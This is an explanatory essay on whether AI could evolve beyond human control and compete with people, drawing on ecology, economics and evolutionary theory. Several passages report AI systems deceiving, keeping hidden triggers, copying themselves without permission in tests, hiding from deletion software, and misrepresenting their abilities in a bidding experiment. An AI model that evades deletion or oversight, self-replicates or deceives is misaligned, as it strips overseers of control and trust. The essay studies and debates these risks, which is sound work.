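The chess example refutes the idea that every increase in ability makes a machine harder to control. It is much weaker against Müller and colleagues, because no chess move affects whether somebody copies or deletes the program. An agent that writes software and holds a company's passwords could take actions that do affect this. A fairer test would give agents of increasing ability the same access to a computer system and measure whether the more capable ones get around their instructions more often.

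A rival doesn't have to be intelligent, either. The rabies virus has five genes and no nervous system, yet it makes infected mammals bite others and pass it on. Müller and colleagues conclude that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. They suggest that the point at which AI can keep evolving toward greater complexity may matter more than AGI. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots could do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

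The rabies virus is good evidence that an organism can manipulate cleverer ones, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon AI might do so. Viruses evolved such abilities over an enormous number of generations, and for nearly all of that time no host could study them.

### How imperfect control selects for escape

Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will favor the systems that can evade control. Widespread use of antibiotics has bred resistant bacteria in the same way. Suppose a million copies of a program have spread across the internet, and 100 of them happen to have a change that hides them from the software people use to delete the program. The software deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies remain, so the hidden ones make up 9% of the total instead of 0.01%. If all the survivors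 multiply equally and the software runs again, the hidden copies make up 99%.

A weaker tool that deleted only half of the ordinary copies each round would take 14 rounds to leave the hidden ones in the majority. So strong but imperfect control can speed up the evolution of resistance. But the stronger tool also cuts the population from a million to about 1,100 in one round, and a small population has fewer chances to produce a useful mutation. If no copy could hide at the start, two rounds would leave about one copy. Imperfect control is therefore most useful early, before resistant variants exist.

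Boudry accepts this argument about escaped systems, but he and the PNAS authors disagree about whether a similar argument applies to the AI that companies and hobbyists develop now.

### Whether many breeders are still breeders

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that it is still breeding when many people do the selecting. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from the separate choices of thousands of farmers and dog owners, who had no central plan and often didn't think of what they were doing as breeding. Boudry adds that people's different tastes should pull AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that all of it will become selfish.

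This assumes that breeders want different things. Laufer and colleagues found that developers who fine-tune published models tend to change them in the same directions. Nearly all buyers of agents, for example, may want them to keep trying when something blocks their way, and a very persistent agent could be hard to stop.

Different people also select AI systems at different stages. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favor the versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favor those that are good at attacking. Müller and colleagues argue that this could bring back selfish traits. Boudry grants that the results could be harmful, but he thinks the harm comes from what people want, as it does with cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more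 THC, its intoxicating ingredient. Boudry compares this to saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people by making its fur fluffy. He thinks that isn't exactly false, but it adds nothing to the fact that people like fluffy dogs.

The distinction matters in practice because a court can fine a company that breeds an addictive product, and the company can withdraw the product, but there is nobody to fine when a program copies itself without an owner.

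### Whether AI deception has evolved

Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already show deceptive abilities and keep hidden triggers despite ordinary safety measures, which makes it harder for breeders to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. They learn from text by people, who often lie, so when they continue a story about a rogue AI, they write the lies it would tell, just as they declare undying love in a romance. Deception would be Darwinian only if deceptive systems left more descendants than honest ones over many generations. Boudry thinks the opposite happens, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies toward better-behaved models, with each release scoring higher on safety tests.

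The models could be scoring higher because they are becoming more honest, or because companies are removing only the dishonesty that their tests detect. Boudry and Friederich discuss a related possibility, that an AI might understand how people select it and hide its motives. They object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, since a system has no reason to hide selfish motives unless it already has them.

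Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that successful deception in biology spreads the deceiver's genes, but that a language model has nothing similar to gain because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That seems too strong. If people give high ratings to wrong answers that sound convincing, developers may train the next model on those ratings or continue from the version that earned them. This doesn't require the model to want anything, just as a moth can have misleading wing markings without wanting to deceive.

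Boudry also distinguishes an animal's lasting drives from the narrow, temporary goals that programmers give to software. He thinks an AI system will do nothing unless someone asks it to. A reader replied in a comment under the essay that agents already pursue goals for about an hour, and that this length doubles about every seven months. Longer tasks don't by themselves give a system a wish to survive, but they make Boudry's description of a machine that sits idle between questions a less complete account of how people use AI.

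### The 2026 exchange over how near the danger is

Boudry condensed his argument into a letter, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called their view of how close it is "overstated". *Reply to Boudry* (2026) begins with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think that AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

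Boudry objects that this counts the risks of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. During the Covid pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may be an exception. The dispute then returns to how probable such risks are, because a rule that prepares for the worst case gives little guidance when experts disagree about whether that case is possible.

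Müller and colleagues also argue that developers may miss rare failures in testing, because they can observe what a complex system does but can't fully understand how it works. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses. Developers who test it 3,000 times have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and they would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then use the model 100 million times, it fails about 10,000 times.

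Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already conceded that this carries risks, and that some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. However, a poisonous potato makes a few families ill before farmers stop growing it, whereas a fault in a popular AI model is present in every copy at once, so breeders of AI have less opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

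To assess how near the danger is, Müller and colleagues point to tests in which AI systems have copied themselves without permission. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Exact copies wouldn't evolve, though, and any copies would need somewhere to run where people didn't delete them.

Müller and colleagues had asked in their original paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry thought this was a poor comparison, because the Covid virus came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, whereas people have bred AI for its entire history. Müller and colleagues say he misunderstood their point, which was that experts already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter rules could have made this less likely. Boudry doubts anyone had mapped all the possible routes,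 and thinks it will be just as hard to predict which escaped AI systems might cause trouble.

Neither side gives a date or a probability. Müller and colleagues urge caution about any timescale because AI development lacks openness, but they also want regulation immediately. Those positions are consistent if the burden of regulation is small compared with the possible damage. Boudry has the better case about the present, since neither side can point to a population of AI systems that already evolves outside human control. That absence is weaker evidence about the next few years, because the abilities such a population would need are improving quickly.

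### A market of twenty agents

Nearly all of this debate relies on analogies with animals, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

1. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.
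2. Agents began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.
3. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers were free, but each token that an agent wrote cost 1.
4. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. A new agent replaced it, with a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

A third condition had no money, and the program replaced two agents at random each round, to show how prompts change through rewriting alone. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. They never mentioned the payments to the agents or to the model that rewrote the prompts. The agents had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan a strategy.

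| | Wrong answers cost money | Tokens cost money | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round to last | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Average tokens per answer, first round to last | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding agents with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The payment rules explain most of this. When wrong answers cost money, an agent has to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. When tokens cost money, an agent that writes 309 tokens a round loses 209 each time and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. To survive all 25 rounds, it has to average 140 tokens or fewer. That leaves little room to work through a long multiplication, and accuracy collapsed even though it had no price in that market. Across all the agents, accuracy and token count had a correlation of 0.82.

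The change is visible in the agents' prompts. Survivors of the market that punished mistakes had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the market where tokens cost money, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another made silence mandatory. In eight of the ten runs of that market, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

Accuracy also rose without selection, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the model that rewrote the prompts may also have tended to make them more careful, which would count as transmission in the Price equation. That tendency would make the collapse in the other market more impressive, since selection there probably had to overcome it.

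Pilgrim and colleagues say that the cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones that Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. The results support Hendrycks, as well as Müller and colleagues, on one point. Selection produced a harmful trait that nobody asked for, because it was linked to a trait that the market rewarded. Müller and colleagues fear the same kind of link between intelligence and escaping control.

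On whether AI is becoming a rival, the study fits Boudry's view better. The researchers set the payments and the rules for copying, so this was a breeder scenario. The same starting prompt led to opposite kinds of agent in the two markets, as one would expect if the breeders' choices decide the outcome. A fine for wrong answers would probably have prevented the collapse, though Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market with both charges. No agent tried to gain power or copy itself. The experiment shows how careless breeding can go wrong, but it used only one model and one very simple task.

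Other experiments that Pilgrim and colleagues describe also give mixed evidence. In one, agents played a game about giving to each other, and the more successful ones passed advice to the next generation. Cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those that used GPT-4o. In another, agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts as a result. This is some evidence against Boudry's claim that AI doesn't benefit from deception, but each agent changed itself, so it wasn't natural selection.

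### What both sides accept about feral AI

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues agree that it would be dangerous for AI to evolve without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works as well in computers as in living things. He and Friederich expect AI systems that competed for survival over many generations to resist being switched off. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI is bound to escape eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further and want all reproduction of AI to stay under centralized human control, which they say must be absolute and complete. Such control would be very hard to combine with the free publication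 of model weights.

Szathmáry and Boudry disagree about how bad an escape would be. Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace or dominate humanity. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He thinks docile AI systems would help people hunt down the feral ones, and he points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

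Parasites do sometimes wipe out their hosts. A fungal disease appears to have driven dozens of amphibian species extinct since the 1970s. But parasites also need their hosts, which limits how much harm they can do before they harm themselves. An escaped AI would need computers and electricity, and for now it would need the people who maintain them, but that dependence might not last. Boudry mentions an exception in a footnote, which is that early humans, who were far more intelligent than their prey, hunted several large animals to extinction. He answers that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI, which could be just as intelligent.

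An AI that people had trained to be helpful might keep some of that training even if it escaped. A reader of Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants return to the wild, adds that domestication can make organisms worse at surviving there, although many have survived anyway, sometimes to people's great frustration.

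If both sides want to prevent an ecosystem scenario, somebody has to be able to recognize one. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't enforce the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose that developers assess five properties of a system:

1. whether it can create new copies or instances of itself;
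2. whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
3. whether those things can change, for example through rewriting or fine-tuning;
4. whether something selects among the versions, such as a benchmark, sales or success at avoiding detection;
5. what the system can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The agents in the simulated market had prompts that persisted, changed and underwent selection, but they couldn't copy themselves and had access only to a tool for submitting answers. An ordinary test of a model's abilities wouldn't reveal this combination, because it depends on the software around the model. Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to record which earlier versions their prompts, memories and tools came from, and to release a system only if it can't acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision.

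Most of these are yes-or-no rules, which are easier to enforce than a scale but don't show how close a system is to spreading. Epidemiologists measure this for diseases by the average number of people each patient infects, and a similar measure might work for AI. If each copy of a program makes an average of 0.8 further copies before people delete it, 1,000 copies will produce about 4,000 more and then die out. At 1.2, 1,000 copies will grow to about 38,000 after 20 generations. Inspectors could estimate this average in a sealed test environment. But a variant that hid slightly better could raise it from 0.8 to above 1, so they would have to measure it again whenever the program changed.

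## Whether outperforming people makes AI a competitor

Ecologists say that two populations compete when each reduces the other's growth, usually because both need something scarce. Two kinds of bird that nest in the same tree holes compete even if they never meet, regardless of which sings or flies better. By this definition, a program that spreads faster than people can delete it isn't a competitor just because it is growing.

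### How ecologists model competition

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the standard equations in the 1920s:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N is the size of a population, dN/dt is how fast it is growing, and r is its growth rate when it has plenty of room. K is the carrying capacity, the number of members the environment could support if the other population were absent. The interaction terms, α₁₂ and α₂₁, measure how much of one population's room each member of the other takes up. If α₁₂ is 0.5, each member of population 2 takes up half the room that a member of population 1 would.

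If K₁ is 1,000, K₂ is 800, α₁₂ is 0.5 and α₂₁ is 0.4, the populations stop changing at 750 and 500, because 750 + 0.5 × 500 is 1,000 and 500 + 0.4 × 750 is 800. Both are smaller than they would be alone, but both survive. If α₂₁ is 0.9 instead, the 1,000 members of a full population 1 use up 900 of population 2's places, more than the 800 it has. Population 2 then shrinks until it dies out, however high its growth rate r is.

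Changing the signs of the interaction terms turns competition into other relationships. If α is negative, the other population adds places instead of taking them.

| Relationship | α₁₂ | α₂₁ | Final size of population 1 | Final size of population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Competition, both survive | 0.5 | 0.4 | 750 | 500 |
| Competition, one dies out | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0 |
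| Mutual benefit | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1,750 | 1,500 |
| Population 1 is a parasite | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1,167 | 333 |

At present, the relationship between people and AI looks closer to mutual benefit than to competition. People build AI's chips and pay for its electricity, and most people who buy AI do so because they find it useful. But this could change, and AI may already benefit some groups of people and harm others.

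The other terms are hard to define for AI. Its population size might be the number of models, of running copies or of chips. A company can start 10,000 copies of a model and stop them the same day, but ecologists wouldn't count those as births and deaths. The growth rate and carrying capacity depend on how much money and electricity people supply, and α would change with every new model. The human population is easy to count, but losing a job doesn't remove someone from it. It may be more useful to measure how much of a resource, such as electricity or income, goes to people and how much goes to AI.

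The ecologist David Tilman's R* rule concerns the resource directly. R* is the lowest level of a resource at which a population can maintain itself. When several populations depend on the same limiting resource, the one with the lowest R* wins, because it uses the resource down to a level at which the others die faster than they reproduce. In a common version of the model,

R* = m × k / (μ − m)

where μ is the highest possible growth rate, k is the resource level that allows half of that rate, and m is the death rate. Take two kinds of algae that both die at a rate of 0.2 a day. Kind A has a μ of 1 and a k of 10, so its R* is 2.5. Kind B has a μ of only 0.5, but its k is 2, so its R* is about 1.3. A grows much faster when food is plentiful, and B still drives it out.

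A theoretical biologist writing on the Substack blog alexwasburne applies the rule to AI tools that compete for customers, and predicts that small, specialized models will do well because they cost less to run. Between people and AI, the rule would favor whichever can keep going on less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, less than a tenth of what a leading AI chip draws. But in an economy, whoever can earn more from a kilowatt-hour can pay more for it, so needing less energy may not protect people.

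### Ability and control are separate

Neither the equations nor the R* rule includes a term for intelligence. How much a population competes with people depends much more on who controls its copying and its resources than on how intelligent it is.

| | People control its copying and resources | People don't control them |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a skilled task | Chess engines, bloodhounds | Wolves |
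| Not better than people at a skilled task | Sheep | Locusts, the rabies virus |

Bloodhounds and wolves follow a scent far better than any person, but only wolves breed on their own and eat deer and livestock that people want. Locusts have no skill that people would want, yet a swarm can strip a region of its crops.

Like chess engines and bloodhounds, today's leading AI models are not evolutionary competitors to people. That would remain true even if they got much better at every task, as long as companies kept deciding which copies run. An AI system could also become uncontrolled without getting any better, for instance if a bankrupt company left it running on rented computers and it could pay the bills itself.

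### Who gives AI its electricity

AI uses resources that people need, and electricity is the easiest to measure. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects this to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about 75% of the increase.

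Those amounts are small on a world scale. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's totals for all uses as 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 33,600 in 2030. Data centers' share would rise from about 1.7% to 3%. Other consumption would still grow by about 18%, so AI's growth would not shrink the supply for the rest of the world.

Competition for electricity is more likely in places where data centers cluster. Planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA expects that some will never be built. Households near these clusters might pay more for power even as the world's supply grows.

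People decide who gets this electricity, whereas no one allocates the food that locusts eat. Companies choose where to build and how much to pay, grid operators grant or delay connections, and governments set the rules. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, batteries and data centers, have stalled in connection queues, according to WAM's *IEA* (2026).

Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, is less reassured by human control. Estep points out that AI companies, for their own reasons, already pursue most of what instrumental convergence would lead a system to seek for itself, including energy, computers, money and protection from being switched off. Investment in data centers reached $565 billion in 2025 without any model having to seek it.

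If people keep giving AI more resources because doing so is profitable, its share could grow much as a competitor's would. The important difference is that people could stop. Stopping gets harder as more people depend on AI for their income, but a government can still limit AI's growth by refusing building permits.

### Comparative advantage

Jobs are another resource that people and AI might compete for. Economists who doubt that AI will take all the jobs usually rely on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the work for which they give up the least other output. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains it with two growers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up only 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4, so she should concentrate on bananas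 and leave most of the carrots to him.

| | Adam | Betty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each splits their time equally | 4 carrots, 1 banana | 5 carrots, 2.5 bananas | 9 carrots, 3.5 bananas |
| Adam grows only carrots, Betty mostly bananas | 8 carrots | 2 carrots, 4 bananas | 10 carrots, 4 bananas |

If Adam and Betty trade 1 banana for 3 carrots, Adam ends up with 5 carrots and 1 banana, and Betty with 5 carrots and 3 bananas. Both have more than before. The arithmetic would be the same if Betty were an AI system, so being worse than a machine at everything doesn't by itself make a person useless.

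Comparative advantage protects wages only while computing has more valuable uses than replacing workers. If the computing needed to replace an accountant for an hour could earn $500 designing drugs, nobody would use it for accounts, and the accountant would keep a job at $50 an hour. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives this as a reason for hope, provided that computing stays limited, and identifies the main danger as AI taking the land and energy that people need. But if computing became so plentiful that its next best use earned only $1, the accountant's hour would be worth about $1 too. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge in this way on the cost of the computing that could replicate a worker's skills.

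### When wages can fall

The economist Anton Korinek accepts comparative advantage but denies that it guarantees anyone an income. Both sides gain from trading, but the gains can shrink. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) gives the example of horses, which still have a comparative advantage over people in some work, though engines have made them far less valuable. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

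The horses are also a useful test of what counts as a competitor. Tractors and cars didn't breed or seek resources, but the horse population still collapsed because people controlled horse breeding and no longer needed as many horses. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so a fall in their wages wouldn't reduce their numbers as directly, though it could still leave them very poor.

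Korinek's argument depends on which part of the economy is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution it was land. Population grew until most people could barely feed themselves, and one more worker added almost nothing. Industry made labor the scarce part, since people could build machines faster than they could raise workers, and output per person in rich countries rose about 20-fold. If machines can do any work that people can, output becomes

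Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labor and M is the machines that replace it. F turns these inputs into output. Because M is simply added to L, a firm has no reason to pay a person more than it would pay for a machine that does the same work. As companies build more machines, labor stops being scarce.

A fall in wages would do less harm if everything else got cheaper at the same rate, but in his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, which people need for food. For example, if machine translation costs $5 a page, a translator who does 10 pages a day can earn at most $50 a day. If it then drops to 50 cents a page, the translator can earn at most $5 a day. If food and rent fall from $20 a day to $10 over the same period, the translator can no longer afford them.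 In Tilman's terms, wages have fallen below the human R*. This is the clearest way that outperforming people could become competition in something like the ecological sense, and it requires machines to be cheap as well as good.

Wages may also rise for years before full automation, because people become more productive while some tasks still require them. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modeled this as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in equipment, which raises them. In one simulation, wages rose until machines did about 80% of tasks, then collapsed. If enough tasks always remain too complex to automate, wages may rise forever. A long rise in wages would therefore be weak evidence against a later collapse.

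Other economists are less sure that it will. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that in the simplest models wages rise even after machines can do everything, because people keep their old abilities and gain new trading partners, but it accepts that wages might instead fall to zero. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of dropping below what people need to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Much of the disagreement is about whether land and energy will limit the economy. People could live well on low wages if they owned shares in the machines or received government payments.

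Some work might keep its value because a person does it. In *Transformative AI*, a speech for the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists sports, the arts, religious practice, human connection and oversight of AI. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters, for example, even though a chess program on a phone would beat them.

The forecasts for the next few years are much milder. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's own institute, gives three scenarios up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. In the extreme one, the economy is 32.4% larger than it would have been without AI, while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45.2% (reported in Tabarrok, 2026, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*). Since 0.452 × 1.324 is almost exactly 0.6, workers as a group earn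 about the same total as they would have without AI.

Total income can stay the same while some workers lose a lot. If 100 workers earn $60,000 each, and then 30 of them drop to $20,000 while the rest rise to about $77,000, the total hasn't changed. The 30 would have good reason to think they had lost a competition, although most of their former income would have gone to other people.

### What young mathematicians expect

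Mathematicians are among the first to face this prospect in a field where AI has beaten the best people. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, and well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

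The survey measures expectations, and the most worried people may have been the most likely to answer. Respondents who gave a lower chance of staying may expect universities to hire fewer people, or they may have found a better-paid job or lost interest in the field.

Universities and funders decide how many mathematicians to employ, and AI models do not themselves compete for these positions. Institutions could decide that they need more mathematicians to explain and teach what AI has proved. But expecting job losses can cause some of them. A student who thinks there will be no jobs may leave before any have been cut, and a department with fewer students may then hire fewer professors.

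### Losing influence without a rival species

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system seeks power and every one does what its owner asks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work.
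2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work, including the work of making decisions.
3. Companies and governments that replace people outcompete those that don't.
4. Once these systems need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people also have less money and bargaining power with which to object.
5. Losses in one area spread to others, as when companies use their profits to influence the law.

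A ruler who needs taxes has a reason to educate workers and keep them content, and one who needs soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil, which depends less on its citizens and often listens to them less. Using the AI taxes to support people who have lost their jobs would give them an income, but they would depend on the state for it.

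Norway is an encouraging exception, since it has a lot of oil and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can last if they are in place beforehand. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state needs its citizens for almost nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People would be twice as rich as before but would have little say over most of the economy, so their disempowerment would be relative. If their share fell to 5%, they would have half as much as they started with, and their disempowerment would be absolute. By then, companies running AI might be outbidding people for land and energy, which would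 be competition for resources in the ordinary sense.

Selection still plays a part in this argument, but it acts on companies and states. If firms that insist on human oversight grow by 3% a year and firms without it grow by 8%, two groups that start out equal will diverge until the second has 72% of the business after 20 years and 91% after 50. This can happen without anyone wanting it and without the AI systems copying themselves.

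The third step is therefore the one to examine. Oversight might pay for itself by preventing expensive mistakes, and a law requiring every firm to keep it would remove the advantage of dropping it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies will lobby against such laws and countries will fear falling behind each other. That has often happened, though the history of aviation safety suggests it isn't inevitable.

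*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Chip factories, power lines and data centers need a fairly stable society. If tens of millions of people lost their incomes, the resulting strikes, elections or bank failures might slow AI down long before people became powerless. Such a crisis would be a poor safeguard, but it makes a smooth decline in human power less likely.

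### Merger instead of competition

Some biologists think people and AI might combine instead of competing. In 2025 Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether the two could become a single "evolutionary individual", a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes how they compare this with the origin of complex cells, in which two kinds of microbe merged. They point out that AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, and that people who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it hard to manage without it. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2025) adds that they find it hard to predict whether such a change would be adaptive.

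Dependence isn't enough to create a new evolutionary individual, since people have depended on farmed crops such as wheat for thousands of years without becoming a single individual with them. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection would have to hold for each human–AI pair as a unit, so these pairs would need to produce descendant pairs that resembled them.

An outside rule can produce all of this between partners that have no natural connection. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put equal mixtures, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked the 30 communities closest to yellow, used two samples from each to start new ones, and discarded the other 30. Under this rule, the strains succeeded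 or failed as a mixture instead of separately. After 35 rounds the chosen communities were still yellow. When the researchers picked communities at random, green took over every well because it grew faster.

A society could impose a similar rule on people. In Rainey's example, everyone has to carry an AI device, and each child receives one with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Children already inherit their parents' genes, so a person and their device would, as a unit, have offspring that resembled them.

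Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out three routes by which people and AI might become more closely joined:

- **Lasting AI systems that don't reproduce.** These could affect which people have children, much as cities and schools do. There would be no human–AI pairs with offspring of their own, so this route stops short of a new individual.
- **AI lineages that reproduce separately.** Such lineages could form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of complex cells did with each other. The partners might have conflicting interests, and each would need some way to punish or leave a partner that cheated.
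- **AI that children inherit.** People would make the AI and pass it on as part of a child's upbringing, as in the example of the devices. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual that arises from within a single lineage.

The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey isn't predicting any of this, but he warns that merging might not be good for people. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one became the ancestor of the nucleus, which holds most of the genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost nearly all of its genes. People might likewise provide energy and children while AI handled the information. Having invented AI wouldn't protect them, because selection on the pair would favor whichever arrangement left more descendants. Hochberg is calmer, noting that in many earlier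 transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the result was a more stable form of life.

Inherited AI would evolve much more slowly than the technology changes. If one kind of human–AI pair had 10% more surviving children than the rest, it would take about 48 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. At 25 years a generation, that is about 1,200 years, while companies now replace their models every few months. A child's AI would probably have little in common with the one its parents grew up with, unless families passed on something more durable, such as their records and settings.

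Businesses could change much faster, and without a law about children's devices. They seldom reproduce now, but Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If an AI system stored all of a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, the company's owners could copy the system to a new place, hire new people and have a second company much like the first. A new generation might take weeks. The companies that copied themselves best would spread, and would tend to keep employees who followed the system's instructions.

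A human–AI unit of this kind could succeed without having a mind of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats evolutionary and cognitive individuality as separate questions, and asks what further organization a human–AI composite would need to count as a single thinker. Biologists still argue, for example, about whether an ant colony, which reproduces as a unit, also thinks as one.
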